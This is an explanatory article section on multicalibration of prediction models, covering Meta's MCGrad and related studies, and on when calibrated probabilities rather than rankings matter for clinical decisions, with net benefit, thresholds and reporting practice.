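### MCGrad

MCGrad, a system from Meta, needs no list of groups. It starts with an existing model and adds boosted decision trees, which correct the model's errors a little at a time. The trees receive the facts about each case and the model's current score. A tree might split people by age, then by country, then by score, so that one leaf contains people over 65 in France with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Each leaf therefore combines a group with a score range, and the tree finds it by choosing splits that improve the predictions.

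After each round of trees,

new log odds = θ × (old log odds + correction from the trees),

where θ is a constant, usually close to 1, that MCGrad fits to the data. The new scores then become an input to the next round. MCGrad stops when another round would no longer improve the log score (which Meta calls log loss) on validation data. If even the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

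Using the score as an input is essential. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove that, for this type of method, a group's average score will be approximately right if the added corrections can shift the whole group's scores. If the corrections can also apply to just one range of scores, the final model is approximately multicalibrated once its scores are rounded into bins.

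To prevent overfitting, MCGrad requires the sum of s(1 − s), where s is a person's score, to be at least 20 in each leaf. A leaf needs 80 people if their scores are 0.5, but about 2,000 if their scores are 0.01. A small group therefore can't get its own correction if the event is rare.

### Meta's results

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using logistic regression as the original model. They measured error with the method in *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the scaled ECCE for every group and takes the highest value. Guy and colleagues found that the results are mostly noise from small groups without this scaling. The drawback is that error in a group of 100 people must be about ten times as large as in a group of 10,000 to count as much.

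The table shows the average reduction in this error. The competing tree method, from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), needs a list of groups, as does the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

| Method | Large set of automatically generated groups | Short list of chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Rival tree method | 12% | 51% |
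| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression, same function for everyone | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad's advantage is large only for groups that nobody listed in advance. Some of its gain may also come from boosted trees learning patterns that logistic regression can't, rather than from calibration.

Meta's live tests are harder to explain this way, because the existing models were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. In these tests, each of 27 models ran alongside a version that used MCGrad instead of Platt scaling. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta adopted it for those.

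Meta also evaluated MCGrad on more than 120 models on another internal platform. One metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking. The curve plots the share of flagged cases that are positive against the share of positive cases that are flagged.

| Measure | Share of models that improved | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.4% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 76.7% | +0.3% |
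| AUROC | 80.2% | +0.2% |
| ECE | 86.0% | −53.8% |

Calibration improved far more than ranking did. But MCGrad was compared here with uncalibrated models, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE. The measures were also calculated over all cases together, so they don't show whether calibration improved within groups.

In the worst tenth of cases, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by at least 2%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations. Meta evaluated its own system on its own models, and outsiders can't check any of these results.

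### Models that don't need the extra step

Liu and colleagues proved that a model that predicts well overall can't be badly calibrated for a large group, so good training may leave little to repair. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times.

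The table shows the smooth ECE of the worst-calibrated group in MEPS, a survey of medical care with about 11,000 people.

| Model | No correction | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
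| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Multicalibration did not significantly improve the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. It helped the other three, but for naive Bayes, isotonic regression did nearly as well. Isotonic regression applies the same function to everyone's scores, which can fix every group if all the groups' scores are wrong in the same way.

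The figure is 0.104 for all six models, probably because the best version of the algorithm used all the data for its corrections and left none for training the original model. It would then have built the same predictor from scratch each time. That predictor's accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

Multicalibration can reduce accuracy in practice, despite the theorem, because the corrections need held-out data, which the original model then can't learn from. For a neural network on mortgage applications, calibration in the worst group was best with 40% of the data held out, but accuracy was best with 10%. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2%. Using the same data to train and correct the model avoids this trade-off but often made calibration worse.

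Multicalibration was more useful for images and text, where it improved the worst group's calibration in five of six experiments. For a model that looks for cancer in images of lymph nodes, it reduced that group's calibration error from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six experiments. For a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it to 0.043.

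Later tests give more reason to correct models. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* also finds that some uncorrected models have little error, but concludes that correction generally reduces it further. Tax and colleagues dispute the claims that isotonic regression is competitive and that multicalibration must reduce performance.

Differences in data and measurement may explain much of this disagreement. Hansen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.5% of a dataset, which is about 50 people in MEPS, and fewer in the test set. In groups this small, chance alone could produce much of a worst-group error of 0.08 and hide a real improvement. Tax and colleagues used a measure that gives small groups less weight, and some of their datasets had over a million people. On MEPS, they too found little evidence of miscalibration, and MCGrad reduced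 the error by only 3%, compared with 93% on their largest employment dataset.

A sensible approach is therefore to check each group's calibration first, then try isotonic regression, which is quick and has no settings to tune. Multicalibration is worth trying if large errors remain and there is enough data to correct them.

### Missing and disputed groups

Correcting each group separately requires knowing a person's group whenever the model scores them, not just during testing. If group labels are missing, a proxy such as a BISG score can stand in for them. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) show in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* that proxies can give an upper limit on the true multicalibration error, and that correcting a model for the proxy groups can substantially reduce errors for the real groups.

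Such a limit is weaker for small groups, as a simple version shows. Suppose the scores are right on average for a proxy group, but the proxy gets group membership wrong for 4% of the population. Those people can shift the real group's average error by at most 0.04 divided by the group's share of the population. The limit is 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 40% of the population, but 80 points for one that makes up 5%.

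Outcomes can be missing too. A hospital might know of some confirmed cases of a disease but not who else has it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration from a representative sample of confirmed cases, a sample of the whole population and the base rate. If the base rate is 10% and 5% of confirmed cases are in a certain group and score range, then 0.5% of the population have the disease and are in that group and range. If 1% of the population is in that group and range, then 50% of the people there have the disease.

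Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that using group labels based on sensitive characteristics can also be illegal in some contexts. They suggest that multicalibration avoids this problem because it covers any group that a simple rule can identify. But the corrections may still depend on race if it is one of the inputs. If it isn't, they can fix racial differences only as far as those differences can be detected from the other inputs. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, adding ten inputs did not remove the errors for Asian people.

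People may also disagree about which groups to include. A single "Asian" group was too broad for the heart disease equations tested in California, but there is no natural place to stop subdividing. Hansen and colleagues point out that almost any imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it classified wrongly.

Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups. With MCGrad, they don't have to do this, but they still have to choose which characteristics to consider. MCGrad's corrections can also make predictions worse if the population later changes.

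### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the amount of data needed depends on the permitted error, ε. For ordinary calibration, it grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many cases. For multicalibration, it grows roughly as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can increase as the permitted error shrinks, so halving the error takes eight times as many. With a fixed number of groups, the rate is again 1/ε², but each added group may double the number of cases needed, because it can double the number of combinations of group membership.

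The best methods don't need to estimate every combination separately, and the data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 would roughly double it. The size of the smallest group matters more. According to Hansen and colleagues, the known limits on the data needed grow at least in inverse proportion to that size, so including groups half as large takes at least twice as much data.

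Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that MCGrad's approach still has these drawbacks, because its trees must be complex enough to isolate each group and score range, and more complex trees need more data.

The 1/ε³ result also guarantees less for small groups, because it limits each group's error only after multiplying it by the group's share of the population. With ε at 0.01, the scores of a group that makes up 5% of the population could still be wrong by an average of 20 percentage points.

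## Which uses need calibrated probabilities, and which need only a good ranking?

Whether calibration matters depends on what people do with the scores. It helps to know when it does, because correcting a model for every group takes data that small groups often don't have.

Suppose a calibrated model predicts a 5% risk of having a disease for 400 people, 12% for 500 people and 40% for 100 people. Because the model is calibrated, 20, 60 and 40 people in these groups have the disease. A second model doubles every prediction, to 10%, 24% and 80%. Both models rank people in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.70.

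| Use | Calibrated model | Doubled model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the 100 people at highest risk | The right 100 | The same 100 |
| Treat everyone with a risk above 20% | 100 people | 600 people |
| Predict the number of cases (120 in fact) | 120 | 240 |
| Tell someone in the middle group their risk | 12% | 24% |

Doubling the risks does no harm in the first row, but it does in the other three.

### Filling a fixed number of places

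A clinic with 100 places only needs to know which 100 people rank highest. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) match measures to decisions like this. If the number of places is known, a natural measure is the share of chosen people who have the disease, which is 40% for both models here. If the number may vary, they recommend AUROC, which covers every cut-off.

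AUROC is less suitable when the cut-off depends on the harm of each kind of error rather than on the number of places available. Building on work by the statistician David Hand, Flores and colleagues show that a calibrated model's AUROC reflects its average loss when the model's own scores serve as the thresholds. If most of the scores are near 5%, AUROC mainly reflects decisions at thresholds near 5%. But the threshold should depend on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and that doesn't depend on the model's scores.

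Ranking is also enough only if the model's errors are the same for everyone on the list. If a model doubled its risk estimates for women but was accurate for men, a woman with an actual risk of 12% would get a place ahead of a man with a risk of 20%.

### Totals and individual risks

Adding up scores gives an accurate total, such as the size of a racial group, as long as the average score is right, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But whether the average is right depends on the population. In the test of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434. A hospital that used the scores to plan its operations would have planned too few.

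Telling people their own risk is more demanding, because each person is given one number, which may fall anywhere on the scale. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. A prediction that is much too high gives false hope to couples already under stress, however well the model ranks them. Such a model therefore needs to be well calibrated across the whole range of predictions that couples receive.

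### Deriving a threshold from harms and benefits

Decisions about treatment often depend on a threshold. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't, each compared with not treating them. For a person with risk r, the expected benefit is rB and the expected harm is (1 − r)H. Treatment is worthwhile if

rB > (1 − r)H, which means r > H / (H + B).

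The threshold t is therefore H / (H + B). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

A doctor who uses ADNEX's usual threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. According to the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5% a doctor accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% up to 1.5.

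Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For a calibrated model, that threshold is the base rate, which was 49% among the women in the ADNEX test. Using it would mean treating a missed cancer as only slightly worse than an unnecessary operation.

A model can support decisions at one threshold even if many of its probabilities are wrong. As Flores and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, people's scores and actual risks only need to be on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the doubled model puts only the middle group on the wrong side, because it gives them a risk of 24% when their actual risk is 12%. With a threshold of 30%, both models select the same 100 people.

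If doctors or patients use different thresholds, the probabilities must be well calibrated over more of the curve. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a measure for this case, the cutoff calibration error. It is the worst error over all intervals of scores, much as the ECCE is based on the worst run of neighbouring scores. A low value therefore limits the error above any threshold.

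When a threshold has to work on new data, the model with the highest AUROC may not be the most accurate. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) compared 11 systems that check whether a generated text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, he used the other eight to fit Platt scaling, which converts scores into probabilities, and then applied a threshold of 0.5. The system with the highest average AUROC, 0.815, had an accuracy of 74%, while a system with an AUROC of 0.807 had the highest accuracy, 75%.

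That difference is small, and accuracy can be misleading. On one dataset, a simple measure of word overlap had the worst AUROC but the second-best accuracy, 89.8%. Three other systems had the same accuracy, probably because all four gave nearly every text the same label.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how good the decisions are at a given threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

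TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people. The weight t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts the harm of false positives into an equivalent number of true positives. At a threshold of 20%, the harm of four false positives equals the benefit of one true positive.

Here are the results for the 1,000 people at that threshold.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
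|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 40 | 60 | 0.025 |
| Doubled model | 100 | 500 | −0.025 |
| Treat everyone | 120 | 880 | −0.100 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the doubled model is worse than treating nobody, although its AUROC is the same as the calibrated model's. Using it means also treating the 500 people in the middle group, of whom 60 have the disease and 440 don't. The harm from those 440 unnecessary treatments equals the benefit from 110 necessary ones.

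A miscalibrated model can still be useful. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have given 0.43. Compared with that policy, ADNEX missed 20 cancers but avoided 296 unnecessary operations, and at this threshold avoiding those operations counts as much as treating 33 cancers. The net gain is equivalent to treating 13 more cancers among 894 women. The gain was modest despite an AUROC of 0.91 because nearly half of the women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a good policy.

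A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* credits Vickers and colleagues with introducing the method in 2006 and reports that a PubMed search found more than 3,400 results for 2022. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

The Brier score is proportional to the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, if each false positive at threshold t counts as a loss of t and each false negative as a loss of 1 − t, the same trade-off as in net benefit. A person without the disease who has a score of s is a false positive at every threshold up to s, and those losses add up to s²/2. A person with the disease is a false negative at every threshold above s, which adds up to (1 − s)²/2. Each total is half of that person's squared error, and the Brier score is the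 mean of the squared errors. The log score averages the same losses but gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

Critics object that the Brier score averages over all thresholds, including ones no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This version suits a developer who has to choose a model before knowing the exact threshold.

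### Three diseases, with and without race

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) studied how much miscalibration by race affects medical decisions. Their earlier work on diabetes had found that leaving out race changed few screening decisions. Here they took established American models that use race to predict the risk of three diseases, and made a race-unaware version of each. The race-unaware version averages a person's predicted risk over the possible races, weighted by how common each race is among people with the same other risk factors.

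The race-unaware versions were clearly miscalibrated judged against the originals. They underestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. But the decisions hardly changed. The last two columns give net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same decision either way | Race-unaware model, compared with treating nobody | Further gain from including race |
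|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT screening | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

(Coots and colleagues subtract the cost of treatment from everyone treated, so their net benefit is the usual one multiplied by 1 − t. At these thresholds the difference is small.)

Most people's decisions stay the same because both estimates are on the same side of the threshold. A person whose estimated risk of cardiovascular disease changes from 15% to 20% should take statins either way.

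As with diabetes, the people whose decisions change have little to gain. The study counts an appropriate treatment as worth 1 and subtracts t for any treatment, so treating someone with risk r is worth r − t on average. For statins, t is 0.075, so someone with an actual risk of 8.5% who misses out on them because the model predicted 7% loses 0.085 − 0.075, or 0.01. If 2% of people lose that much, the average loss is 2 per 10,000, which is the study's result for cardiovascular disease.

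Rationing changes this, because the cut-off depends on supply and may be far above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. Suppose there are only enough statins for the roughly one quarter of people in the study whose predicted risk is above 12%. If someone with an actual risk of 14% loses their place to someone with an actual risk of 10%, the loss is 0.04, four times as large as before. More people's decisions change as well. With this cut-off, including race would raise the net benefit for Black people by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of about 533. At the ordinary thresholds, no racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

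Rationing needs only a good ranking, but the ranking has to be right across groups. If calibration differs by race, the scores can put people from different groups in the wrong order.

Net benefit also depends on how the places are filled. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate the net benefit a model can achieve when resources are limited. Suppose there are 100 places in the example of 1,000 people. If the places go to the people with the highest scores, the doubled model has the same net benefit as the calibrated one, 0.025. Its net benefit averages −0.004 if they go to whichever of its 600 flagged people arrive first.

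The three-disease results depend on the original models being right, which Coots and colleagues assume for illustration. That assumption may not hold for cardiovascular disease, because they used older equations that critics suspected of overestimating risk. The breast cancer data also lacked family history, so the researchers generated it at random from national rates for each race. They also assume that treatment is equally valuable for everyone who needs it, and the case for including race could be stronger if some groups benefit more. Small average gains can also add up, since a gain of 2 per 10,000 across 50 million people would be worth as much as 10,000 appropriate treatments.

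### What a sound evaluation reports

The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure's expected value should be best when the predicted probabilities are correct, and the measure should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or weight them properly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, but the popular F1 score, an average of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate, meets neither.

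The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists two essentials besides AUROC and a calibration plot: a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the event. A full evaluation of a model for several groups would contain:

- **AUROC with a confidence interval.** No AUROC is high enough to establish by itself that a model is useful.
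- **A smoothed calibration curve**, with a confidence band and a histogram of the scores. The ratio of observed to expected cases shows whether totals will be right.
- **A proper score, split into calibration error and refinement error.** Van Calster and colleagues leave proper scores out of their essentials because they find separate measures more informative, but they recommend them for comparing models on the same data.
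- **Net benefit over the plausible thresholds**, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating nobody.
- **The same results for each group, with the numbers of people and events.** Early advice was to have at least 100 to 200 events, and comparisons often need more.

For the rest of a study, *TRIPOD+AI* (2024) lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a model's quality and risk of bias.

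Good results on all these measures don't prove that using a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients while having good discrimination or calibration after hospitals start using it, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated, and the prediction will look correct. The researchers therefore recommend evaluating a model's effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

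### What researchers report in practice

Most studies fall well short of this. Liu, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, audited 101 AI models that predict heart attacks, strokes and related diseases, published from 2020 to early 2026. They found no interpretable measure of calibration for 58% of the models, and no analysis of net benefit or an equivalent for 50%. Researchers had tested only 18% on patients from a different place or time. Models with a high AUROC were no better documented than the rest.

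How often studies assess calibration varies widely across other medical fields. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI models for sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, on age-related muscle loss, found one in 10 of 28 studies and decision curves in 6. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* found higher rates, with calibration results for 22 of 35 models and decision curves for 11, but it counts a Brier score as a calibration result, which Liu and colleagues do not. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found the highest rate of calibration assessment, at 72.5% of studies.

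Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general conference, and at FAccT, which focuses on fairness, while AUROC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score.

Studies also follow the reporting checklists poorly. None of the 28 sarcopenia studies met every applicable item of TRIPOD+AI. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies met 28% of TRIPOD+AI items on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the items in the original TRIPOD. The checklists differ, so this comparison is rough. TRIPOD+AI also appeared after many of the COVID-19 models, so the low figure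 doesn't show that researchers ignored it.
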